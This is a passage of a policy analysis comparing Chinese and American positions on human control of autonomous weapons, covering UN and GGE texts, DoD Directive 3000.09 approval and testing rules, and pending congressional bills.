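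Meanwhile, the vocabulary of controllability spread through China's general AI diplomacy. Wang (2022) reported in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* that Beijing submitted a paper on AI ethics in November 2022 calling for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". The Global AI Governance Initiative followed in October 2023. It covers AI as a whole, and China later summarised its military part as asking countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible. Tsinghua CISS lists the initiative among the sources for its own statement that AI should always remain under human control. Wu Qian cited the initiative a month after its release and applied the same formula to weapons.

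The next full statement came in April 2025, when the Foreign Ministry published *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN. The Chinese text, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, places the demand that people control the relevant weapon systems under "people-centred" principles, in the same sentence as human dignity and human rights and directly after the statement that humans bear final responsibility. In 2021 the demand had been a point about technology. The move brings it closer to the ethical case for human control, although China added no detail about what a person must do.

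Chinese officials don't repeat the demand for human control every time. In October 2025, China's *中国代表团在第 80 届联大一委关于常规武器的专题发言*, a speech at the UN General Assembly, urged restraint in developing AI weapon systems and asked that AI be safe, reliable and controllable. A working paper that China (2025) submitted to the CCW the next month has no sentence on human control. It mostly covers landmines, and its one paragraph on military AI refers readers to the earlier position papers.

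China's Ministry of National Defense addressed the subject again on 11 March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A reporter asked spokesman Jiang Bin about American demands for unrestricted military use of AI, and about its use in operations against Venezuela and Iran. In the ministry's bilingual answer, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, Jiang criticised letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms power over life and death. This focus on decisions is closer to the American concern with judgment than anything in the 2021 paragraphs. But Jiang was criticising another country's conduct, and "excessively" leaves open how much influence would be acceptable.

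The Chinese and English versions of that answer also differ. In Chinese, Jiang said that people should lead (由人主导) in military uses of AI. The English version gave foreign readers a firmer commitment by adding that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control".

In June, disarmament ambassador Shen Jian told a UN meeting that such weapons should remain under human control "at all times", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). China had asked other governments to accept a strict definition of the human role, but none of its main papers since 2016 contains one.

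### Why the wording stays loose

Kania interprets China's position as strategic ambiguity, which keeps its options open while it sounds sympathetic to a ban. On 13 April 2018, China's delegation said it wanted to prohibit the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the country's air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms the same day. Kania also points to the Chinese military's doctrine of "legal warfare", which treats law as a way to restrict an opponent, and suggests that Beijing may have hoped to pressure democracies, whose publics care more about the issue.

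Chinese diplomats and soldiers also differ in their definitions. A 2011 dictionary of Chinese military terms, which Kania quotes, defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. The definition doesn't mention humans, but it is old, as Kania acknowledges, and it describes a kind of weapon without setting a policy for using it.

In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a more recent critic, Gerald Mako, makes a related argument that China's framework leaves considerable room for autonomy and fits a human *on* the loop better than one who approves each target. The 2022 paper supports this. However, Mako is wrong to write that China has consistently insisted on "meaningful human control". China dismissed that phrase as vague in 2016, and its later papers refer simply to "human control". The omission matters because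 the campaigners added "meaningful" to exclude the kind of nominal control that Mako worries about.

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of human-machine interaction and trace them to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. On this explanation, the ambiguity need not be deliberate. An official promoting the AI industry, an officer who wants faster weapons and a diplomat courting developing countries can all endorse "necessary human-machine interaction" and mean different things by it.

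Both accounts explain part of the record. A government without a plan might well translate 可控 in two ways within a few months and drop its main formula from a working paper. But China's attempt in September 2026 to delete the limits on area and duration from the GGE's draft, while supporting a strong general phrase, looks more deliberate. Kania's evidence about motive is still circumstantial, because a ministry and an air force can make awkward announcements on the same day simply because neither told the other.

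Scholars writing in Chinese treat the vagueness of "human control" as normal. For *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023) conducted 21 interviews with members of national delegations and observed six GGE meetings. They conclude that the term's looseness gives every side room to explain its position. In their account, the United States and its allies started from "human judgment" but gradually accepted "human control" under pressure from campaigners and developing countries. They group China's 2021 paper with NATO's AI strategy and the Pentagon's plans for responsible AI as examples of major powers supervising the technology through soft ethical rules.

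That comparison helps correct the view that only China is vague. It doesn't explain China's choices, though, because the article is about two other coalitions, one led by the United States and one made up of thirteen developing countries. Zhu and colleagues also have doubts about the concept itself. They expect competition to tempt great powers to hand more firing decisions to machines, and they fear that people will come to rely on the machines' recommendations.

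### Whether "control" means the Party's control

Because the People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, "human control" could be read as the Party's control. Kania comes close to this reading, arguing that Chinese command culture favours centralised control and that officers who hesitate to trust their subordinates will hesitate even more to trust machines. As a civilian parallel, Kania mentions a chatbot that went offline in China after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

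The wording gives little support to the stronger version of the idea. The Party's formula for its authority over the army is "absolute leadership" (绝对领导), which uses a different word from the 控制 (control) in 人类控制 (human control). The controller in the latter phrase is 人类, humankind as opposed to the machine. Neither the 2021 and 2022 papers nor the Tsinghua CISS definition of controllability mentions the Party, and the scholars distinguish controllability from command and control (指挥控制), by which commanders direct and restrain their forces.

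Kania's argument is more convincing as a prediction about behaviour. A military that prizes central control has reason to want predictable weapons that headquarters can stop, whatever its diplomats promise in Geneva. This could make Chinese commanders cautious about autonomy, as Kania expects, but it would not necessarily give more say to the person nearest the attack. The high command might consider a drone swarm perfectly controllable if it took orders from a distant headquarters, even if it did not respond to the lieutenant who could see the target.

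## The power to stop a weapon after launch

A headquarters that relies on controllable weapons needs them to stop when ordered. Engineers can test this more directly than "judgment" or "human control" by launching a drone, sending the command and checking whether it breaks off. The Chinese texts mainly cover a person who wants to stop the weapon for any reason, while the American directive mainly covers a weapon that has exceeded its limits or is not working as intended.

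### What the texts require

In its 2021 position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs requires human control but asks only that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". This wording requires a military to try to keep the ability to suspend a weapon, but not to succeed. For example, an army that fits a spare antenna has made an effort, even if the enemy then jams both antennas and the army can no longer stop the weapon.

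In its 2022 paper, China wrote that acceptable autonomous weapons "can be suspended by human beings at any time". It left out the word "efforts", which makes the ability to be suspended a property that a weapon either has or lacks.

Several provisions of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 address stopping a weapon after launch. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended, or "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". Its controls must also give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The second rule doesn't require these procedures to work after launch, so a missile that operators can deactivate only before launch might comply.

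One of the US Defense Department's AI principles applies after launch and calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A munition that searches for and attacks targets as designed shows no unintended behaviour, so the principle does not cover cases where a commander changes their mind about the attack.

Operators have broader power to stop operator-supervised weapons, and they must be able to use it even when the weapon has failed. However, the department does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

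In its December 2025 draft, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems in Geneva asked states to ensure that weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. By 1 September 2026, according to the United Arab Emirates' delegate, the clause covered weapons that people could deactivate or neutralise "in a timely manner" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal*, 2026, automatic transcript).

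The wording that states adopted three days later may differ from both drafts, because states were still changing the list of measures. Human Rights Watch does not mention deactivation among the provisions that states removed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that some version of the clause survived.

### A lost link at minute ten

Suppose the commander hunting the rocket launcher in the valley now has a munition with a data link, two hours of fuel and the same ten-by-ten-kilometre search area. After ten minutes, the enemy jams the link.

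The munition has 110 minutes of flight left, 92 per cent of its endurance, and nobody can contact it. A lorry at 40 kilometres an hour crosses the area in 15 minutes, so the traffic in the valley could change completely seven times before the munition runs out of fuel.

Its designers might have given it a timer that destroys it at the two-hour mark. Whether that is enough depends on the text:

| Text | What must happen when the link fails | Is a two-hour timer enough? |
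|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Nothing, if the commander intended an unsupervised two-hour search; otherwise the munition must break off | Yes in the first case, no in the second |
| China's 2021 paper | Nothing specific, if the country made efforts to keep suspension possible | Unclear |
| China's 2022 paper | The munition must stop searching to remain acceptable | No |
| GGE draft, December 2025 | Nothing, if the munition can disable itself | Yes, for this clause |

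Under the American directive, whether a munition may keep searching after it loses its link to the operator depends on what the commander intended. If the order was to search the area for two hours, losing the link changes neither the time nor the area, and the munition may continue. If the order was to search only while an operator watched, supervision was one of the "operational constraints" on the attack. Losing the link breaks that constraint, and the munition cannot receive new instructions, so it has to stop.

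The directive's glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and designers must minimise the consequences of failures. The department defines minimising them as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". Designers do not have to pursue the lowest possible risk by building a weapon that never attacks, so a lost link does not automatically end the mission.

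However, the department would have trouble describing this munition as operator-supervised. Operators of such a weapon must be able to stop it during a failure, and jamming is a listed cause of failure. If the munition can be stopped only by radio, jamming would remove an ability that the definition requires. The label would make little difference to approval here, because a munition used offensively to hunt rocket launchers would need senior review with or without supervision.

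China's 2022 paper is harder to satisfy because it requires people to be able to suspend the weapon at *any* time, and the person who set the timer chose only one moment in advance. The timer may still help keep the munition outside China's proposed ban. One condition for the ban is that the weapon is impossible to terminate, which is arguably not true of a weapon with a timer. Even so, the munition would not qualify as acceptable.

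A device that destroys the munition as soon as the link fails would come much closer to meeting the Chinese standard, because a person could stop the munition for the first ten minutes, until the link failed and the device destroyed it. The device would also satisfy the American directive if the commander had wanted constant supervision.

In the GGE's December draft, "and/or" allows a self-destruct device, such as a timer, to replace deactivation by a person. The September wording raises the question of what "timely" means. If a ceasefire begins 45 minutes after the launch of a munition with a two-hour timer, the munition could still attack up to 75 minutes into the ceasefire, even if the timer works as intended.

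Finland's delegate pointed out that an autonomous weapon's software can abort an attack after human operators can no longer do so. This is an advantage over an artillery shell. The software might detect a school bus beside the target launcher and divert the weapon, but it cannot receive news of a ceasefire without a communications link. How much self-deactivation helps therefore depends on the reason for stopping the attack.

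Designers could also choose a compromise between letting the munition continue for two hours and ending its attack at once. They could program it to destroy itself if it doesn't regain contact within 15 minutes. In the valley, it would then be gone by minute 25, well before the ceasefire. None of the texts sets such a limit.

### Jamming and forged commands

Armies have good reason to dislike a weapon that destroys itself when it loses contact. If all the munitions in a salvo of twenty did this, an enemy could defeat them with one jammer. The 15-minute delay would make this harder, because the enemy would have to keep the jammer running, and a powerful transmitter is fairly easy to find and attack. But a patient enemy with several jammers could still succeed.

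One of the main reasons to make weapons autonomous is to keep them working when the enemy jams their communications. China's 2022 paper gives a similar reason for autonomy, which fits poorly with its demand that humans be able to suspend a weapon at any time. To meet that demand during jamming, a weapon needs either a link the enemy can't break or a device that stops it when the link is lost. An unbreakable link may not exist, and stopping the weapon whenever it loses contact gives up much of the advantage that China wants from autonomy.

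Other governments have qualified the power to stop a weapon for similar reasons. At an online consultation in May 2025, France listed deactivation among the situations that call for more direct human control, but only "if necessary and when it is feasible", according to Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025). Russia, which wants each state to choose its own forms of control, named timely intervention and deactivation among the options.

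An enemy might also send forged commands over the stop channel instead of blocking it. This is harder than jamming, which takes only noise on the right frequency, because the enemy must defeat the code that protects the commands. The damage depends on which commands the munition accepts. A forged order to stop wastes one munition, but a forged order to attack a new target could send it into a village.

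The risk of interference is more a reason to limit the channel for stopping a weapon after launch to very few commands than a reason not to have one. Directive 3000.09 requires protection against tampering and cyberattack to match the harm that "unauthorized parties" could do by interfering with a weapon.

A channel that carried only the stop command would be safer in another way, because the munition would not have to transmit anything that might reveal its position. But the operator would then receive no pictures from the munition and would have to learn from another source that the attack should stop.

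### Whether the operator has time

In air defence, an operator may have too little time to stop a weapon even when the link to it works. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds. In that time, a sailor watching an automatic gun would have to notice that it had selected the wrong object, decide to override it and press the switch. Singapore objected on these grounds to requiring control throughout a weapon's operation.

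American rules exempt such defensive guns from senior review only if an operator supervises them. The operator's power to stop the weapon therefore helps exempt it from that review in the cases where the operator has the least time to act.

This rule has a reasonable defence. The exemption covers only weapons that attack objects, and the crew might die if a gun had to wait for a person's approval. The switch is also useful before an attack begins. A sailor who learns that a friendly helicopter will arrive in three minutes can turn off the automatic mode well before it arrives.

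According to Varella, Human Rights Watch argued at the May 2025 consultation that the control a "kill switch" provides "depends on how much time the operator has to intervene". Suppose a munition takes 20 seconds to dive at a target after finding it. An operator who supervises one munition has all 20 seconds to look at the picture and decide whether to stop it. If the operator supervises ten and four dive at once, that leaves an average of five seconds for each.

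The munitions and the switch are the same in both cases, so testing the machine alone would give the same result. Testers would also need to know how many weapons one person supervises and how quickly attacks follow one another. The American directive and the two Chinese papers set no limit on either. At the same consultation, the Interagency Institute warned that human control is meaningful only while the pace of operations stays within human cognitive limits.

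Human Rights Watch concluded more broadly that people should exercise control at the time of an attack and "not long before". It argued that limits lose value the earlier people set them, because the person using the weapon has to weigh civilian harm in conditions that change quickly. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany were among the governments that did not think direct control was always necessary.

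One can reject that broader conclusion and still accept the point about the switch, which is a serious problem for China's phrase "at any time". A sailor may be able to suspend a gun at any moment of an engagement but never have enough time to realise that it is firing at the wrong aircraft. The American definition of operator-supervised weapons deals with this better because it requires operators to be able to stop the weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable. But the requirement applies only to that category, and the department does not specify how much damage is unacceptable.

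### Whether the Chinese wording is stricter

On paper, China's 2022 standard gives people more power to stop a weapon than the American directive does. It requires that people be able to suspend a weapon it classes as acceptable at any time and for any reason. The directive has no such general rule and permits autonomous weapons that nobody can recall. It does require a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its intended limits to break off or ask for instructions, and neither Chinese paper contains an equivalent rule.

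China's qualifiers weaken its standard considerably. The 2021 paper requires only efforts to meet it, and only for "relevant" weapons. The 2022 paper lets countries choose their own specific measures for acceptable weapons, taking into account factors that include "the confrontation on the modern battlefields". A government could cite that phrase to excuse a munition that keeps searching for targets while jammed, although such a munition would not fit the paper's description of an acceptable weapon.

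China weakened the demand further on 1 September 2026, when it asked the GGE to replace the clause on timely deactivation. Its delegate argued that capabilities and situations have their limits, and that some small weapons deactivate automatically once they lose contact. The delegate proposed instead, in English, that "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed" when countries develop these weapons.

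That sentence doesn't mention a person or "any time", and a country could decide that its munition needs no such capability. The example of small weapons is also a weak reason for the change, because a drone that switches itself off as soon as it loses contact would already seem to satisfy a requirement of timely deactivation.

The American delegation also wanted to replace the clause, arguing that IHL "does not abstractly impose time limits" on weapons. Borrowing from the CCW's amended protocol on mines, it proposed measures, "to the extent feasible", to neutralise or deactivate a weapon that no longer serves the military purpose it was activated for. If another munition destroyed the launcher at minute 30, this one would no longer serve its purpose but would have 90 minutes of flight left, so the measure would apply. If a column of refugees entered the valley while the launcher was still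 there, the measure would not apply, because the munition would still serve its purpose.

Ireland was concerned that a long time might pass between a person's judgment and the weapon's attack. In response, the United States proposed a second measure for cases like the refugees. It covered steps to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene, as IHL requires. This was broader than the directive's AI principle because it would apply even if the weapon was working as intended. But it also applied only "to the extent feasible", and the delegate explained that intervening or destroying the weapon is sometimes not feasible.

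What the American measure requires therefore depends largely on when an army has to judge what is feasible. At minute ten, with the link jammed, cancelling the attack is impossible and the measure requires nothing. Before launch, the commander might have been able to choose a munition that aborts its attack when it loses contact, and the measure could then require that choice. The American proposal doesn't specify when feasibility is judged, while the Chinese proposal addresses stopping the weapon only during development, and only "as needed". Neither proposal would clearly have required the munition in the valley to stop when it lost its link.

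## Testing, approval and responsibility inside each military

Long before a commander launches a munition, engineers choose what it will do if its data link fails, testers check that it does this, and officials decide whether the military can field it. US Directive 3000.09 describes these stages in detail. China has published principles for most of them but almost no procedures.

### How the United States approves an autonomous weapon

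Every weapon the directive covers needs testing and a legal review. Autonomous weapons outside four exempt groups also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Horowitz calls these extra reviews a simple checklist based on existing rules.

Army engineers could build a prototype of the munition that hunts rocket launchers and fly it on a test range without senior approval, because the directive does not restrict research or experiments. The first review comes just before the programme enters formal development. The reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

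The Department of Defense lists seven things for the officials to verify. The design must let people exercise judgment over the use of force, keep attacks within the intended time and area, account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and limit failures. The programme must also have plans for testing and for following the department's AI principles, and a preliminary legal review must be complete. The weapon does not yet exist in its final form, so the officials are partly approving what the programme intends to do.

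Engineers then verify and validate the hardware and software, checking that the munition matches its design and does the job the army wanted. Developmental and operational tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unintended behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. For this munition, they might jam the link and park timber lorries among the launchers.

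The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, and a higher standard where an unintended attack could do more harm. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive gives no figures for these, so an outsider could not tell whether the munition would pass if it mistook one lorry in two hundred for a launcher.

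The legal review covers domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Reviewers consider whether troops could use the weapon lawfully, but they cannot determine in advance whether each attack will be lawful. A munition that reliably recognises launchers would probably pass, because a commander could lawfully use it over an empty desert. A commander using it in a valley with a village would still have to consider the danger to the villagers.

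For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials check results instead of plans. The army must have shown that the munition's controls and training let people exercise judgment, and that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. It must also monitor changes in the munition's use and surroundings that could cause failures. The department defines "fielding" as any operational use, even of a prototype, so the army would need this review before taking an experimental munition to war.

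The approval covers only the weapon officials reviewed. If the army later changed the munition to attack all military lorries, the change would probably be large enough to require both reviews again. Smaller software changes need tests to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. Commanders must use the munition in line with its testing, its approval and their operators' training.

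### Exemptions and waivers

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, aircraft, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and also fire only at objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

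Officials have to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review. An internal working group can advise on whether a weapon needs that review, but only when a military service or agency asks. The service that wants the weapon is therefore the first to judge whether it needs review.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews. The waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review. Pressure to field a weapon within weeks could still shorten the tests, since no rule sets their length.

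The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires written notice to the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. An earlier act requires annual reports to the committees through 2029 on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons.

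Basumallik and colleagues point out that the new rule does not require the department to send another notice if it keeps a waiver in force beyond the expected date. They suggest requiring updates, particularly for waivers with no end date.

### A smaller testing office and a faster timetable

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the Pentagon's independent office for checking whether weapons work. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for realistic tests and evaluates the autonomous weapons on its oversight list. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts that would leave the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, as Military Times reported in *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

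By January 2026, the testing office had regained only some of the authorised civilian positions it had lost. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists 89 positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126.

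The number of programmes the office oversaw fell by more than a third, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. According to Scanlon, in February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a streamlined route called the middle tier of acquisition, and its staff warned that the services could use fast routes to avoid tests required by law.

Hegseth said the cuts would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. GAO agreed that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Troops could therefore receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

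GAO's figures cover weapons of every kind, so they do not show how many autonomous weapons lost independent oversight. The directive requires realistic testing whether or not a weapon is on the independent office's list. But for an unlisted weapon, the service that wants to buy it also runs the tests, and does not need the office's approval for the test plan. An army eager for a munition might test it on a range with no timber lorries, which the munition could mistake for targets.

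The testing office removed all its public reports from its website, and two members of Congress demanded an explanation in August 2026, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

Hegseth acknowledged the trade-off in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The reasoning is that troops are in more danger if they wait years for a weapon than if they get an imperfect one now. That is reasonable for a radio, because its users will soon discover a fault and report it. But a munition that mistakes tractors for launchers may hit farmers before anyone discovers the fault.

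The department's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 applies similar reasoning to AI in general. Basumallik and colleagues quote it as calling on the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its makers intend. The memorandum did not repeal Directive 3000.09, so autonomous weapons still needed the reviews the directive requires.

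The White House's June order to update the directive also requires the department to review it every year. These reviews could keep the testing rules current as AI improves, and would also give officials a regular chance to loosen them.

In November, Hegseth issued a corrected memorandum to speed up the department's slow approval process for counter-drone weapons, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Many of these weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway, because they shoot at objects to defend a base or ship while an operator watches.

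#### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memorandum of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

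The command needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would permit a similar command. According to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass a law.

A single headquarters does not by itself reduce human judgment. It could even help, since one staff could write consistent training for drone operators across the services, and the memorandum calls for guidance on robotics career fields. But the mission statement is about building uncrewed weapons quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, and mentions neither human judgment nor testing.

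The command would also complicate the directive's division of work. The military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command must design weapons to allow human judgment, test them and certify their operators. Other combatant commands mainly have to use weapons as approved. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", which would place it between these roles. Unless the updated directive also gives it a service's duties, it could gain a service's powers over drones without the obligation to test them.

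### Human judgment in Congress

The Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, is the most detailed attempt to turn the directive's phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee largely followed it in the defence bill it approved in June, according to the Arms Control Association, and the Republican majority accepted the language. The committee also wants the military to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it is not trying to stop autonomous weapons.

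The Coons-Reed bill improves on the directive in several ways. Its first review comes before prototyping. An approval lasts three years, after which the weapon needs a new one. The bill covers AI capabilities as well as weapons, so it could apply to software that recommends targets.

The bill is less clear about what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. It sets two levels, placing a weapon in level 1 if a malfunction would pose little or no risk to people and in level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The definitions do not specify what a person must do at either level, so a reviewer could put the launcher-hunting munition in level 2 and still not know whether one order may cover a two-hour search.

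The bill's exemptions are also broader than the directive's. A supervised defensive gun is now exempt only from the senior review. Under the bill, it would also be exempt from the statutory requirements for human judgment and testing, although the department's own rules could still apply. Another clause would exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the defence secretary finds it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and then notifies Congress. Any of the defence committees could block this exemption by objecting within 30 days.

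The committee's draft goes further on the power to intervene: it would require weapons to allow supervision, include a way to stop them and have a fail-safe for manual control. Read literally, this would rule out a munition that nobody can contact after launch.

The committee also drew on Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which refers to people's ability to supervise or stop a weapon "when appropriate given system design". If the final law kept this wording, a manufacturer could build a weapon without a radio and then argue that its design makes intervention inappropriate. A third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), proposes design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons too.

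The House bill emphasises responsibility more. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end the use of force. The directive does not require the department to name the person responsible for a particular attack. If a drone hit a clinic and no name had been recorded beforehand, investigators might have to decide whether to start with the general who ordered the mission, the captain who set the search area or the sergeant at the console.

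Knowing who was responsible for a weapon would not be enough to explain what went wrong. The Senate committee's draft would require weapons to record how they selected targets, and the department to maintain a repository of failures and near misses. Investigators could use those records to tell whether a captain drew the operating area carelessly or the software ignored its boundary.

A draft by House members also calls for guidelines on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover, for example, a system that generates a list from which an officer approves fifty names an hour. An existing law may not cover such a system. It requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts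 as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, and a targeting tool might have forty.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, while a vote to bring the committee's version to the Senate floor failed by 50 to 46, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group. Negotiators from the two chambers still had to agree on a text. The Senate draft would also make the independent testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against an adaptive enemy. The Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

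### What China has published

In its 2022 working paper, China supports "a tiered and categorized regulation" of acceptable autonomous weapons but does not list the tiers. It asks the GGE to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons that attack equipment from those that attack people, which may indicate how Chinese officials would define the tiers. If so, a ship's defensive gun would be lightly regulated and a drone that hunts soldiers would be strictly regulated. China has not published the measures it applies to its own weapons.

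| Subject | What China's papers call for | Published rules for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered regulation | Different measures for different weapons and degrees of autonomy | None |
| Training | "Comprehensive and systematic" training for developers and users | None |
| Accountability | A mechanism for AI, with humans ultimately responsible | None |
| Weapons review | Compliance with international humanitarian law | None |
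| Testing | Secure, reliable and manageable weapons | None specific to autonomy |

China's wording on training is broader than the American directive's in that it covers the people who develop weapons as well as those who use them. China also expects both groups to observe ethics and the law. But no public document sets a syllabus, names an examiner or bars an untrained operator from using the weapon.

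China has general military regulations on equipment testing that could apply to AI. Xi Jinping signed an order bringing them into force in February 2022. State media described a sequence of performance trials, operational trials and then assessment in service, which broadly resembles the American one. The military did not release the full regulations, so outsiders cannot tell whether testers must look for unexpected behaviour in AI or who may waive a test.

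China's criminal law also covers soldiers who break the rules on using weapons and cause a serious accident. A court could apply it to an operator who launched a drone without the required checks. But if such checks exist for AI weapons, they are not public. It is also unclear how the law would apply to an operator who followed every rule but whose software failed.

Additional Protocol I requires China to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but not to publish its method or findings. The United States requires such reviews under its own policy. Unlike China, it publishes its rules for these reviews, but both countries keep most of the reviews secret.

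China's civilian AI rules do little to fill these gaps, and strict civilian rules are poor evidence that the rules for military AI are also strict. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public, and the Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission.

### What Chinese officers write and buy

Chinese strategists expect "intelligentized" warfare (智能化战争), in which AI connects sensors, commanders and weapons, and the side that decides faster has the advantage. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a Washington think tank's study of Chinese military writing, cites Chen Hanghui, a scholar at an army college. Chen expected combat to become too fast for the human brain, forcing armies to hand much of their decision-making to machines.

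Such writing shows that officers can discuss the idea openly, but it is not policy. Military journals in every country publish speculation, so a foreign researcher looking for bold claims about AI will tend to find them. Kania also describes officers who want to combine human and machine strengths.

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick looked for doubts in dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare from 2017 to 2022. Chinese experts worried that their military lacked good data, secure networks and adequate testing. They also doubted whether commanders could trust AI that nobody can fully explain and that an enemy might deceive.

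These experts had practical reasons for caution. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its engineers have little combat data of their own. A model trained on orderly exercises may fail when smoke covers the target. An author could have these concerns without any interest in the Geneva talks, so the articles are better evidence of what officers think than a diplomat's speech. But they are still selective evidence, because authors who want more research funding have a motive to stress problems, and secret work does not appear in journals.

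Officers distrust AI, but the leadership also distrusts officers. Blasko's *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019) traces recurring criticisms in Chinese military newspapers. One, the "five incapables", is that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. A general who believes this may welcome software that advises weak subordinates. Those subordinates may then approve whatever it recommends because they lack the confidence to reject it.

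In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), also from CSET, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined more than 66,000 procurement records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published between April and November 2020. They identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. Intelligent and autonomous vehicles were the largest category, with far fewer contracts for command and control or target recognition.

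The results are consistent with a military that was buying AI for many support tasks but had not yet put machines in command. However, the records exclude secret contracts, and the most sensitive weapons are the most likely to be secret. Contracts for "autonomous" boats also seldom specify whether the boats need permission to fire.

A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The two studies cover different periods and use different methods, so the difference between their totals does not measure growth. The later study is mainly about suppliers, which include many private companies and universities. This makes testing more important, because a young software company may know little about how soldiers will use its product or how an enemy will attack it.

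### What American practice shows

The American rules are easier to read than the Chinese ones, but it is almost as hard to find out how the military applies them. The department does not publish a list of the weapons it has approved, rejected or exempted under the directive. It reports these decisions to congressional committees, which are not required to share them.

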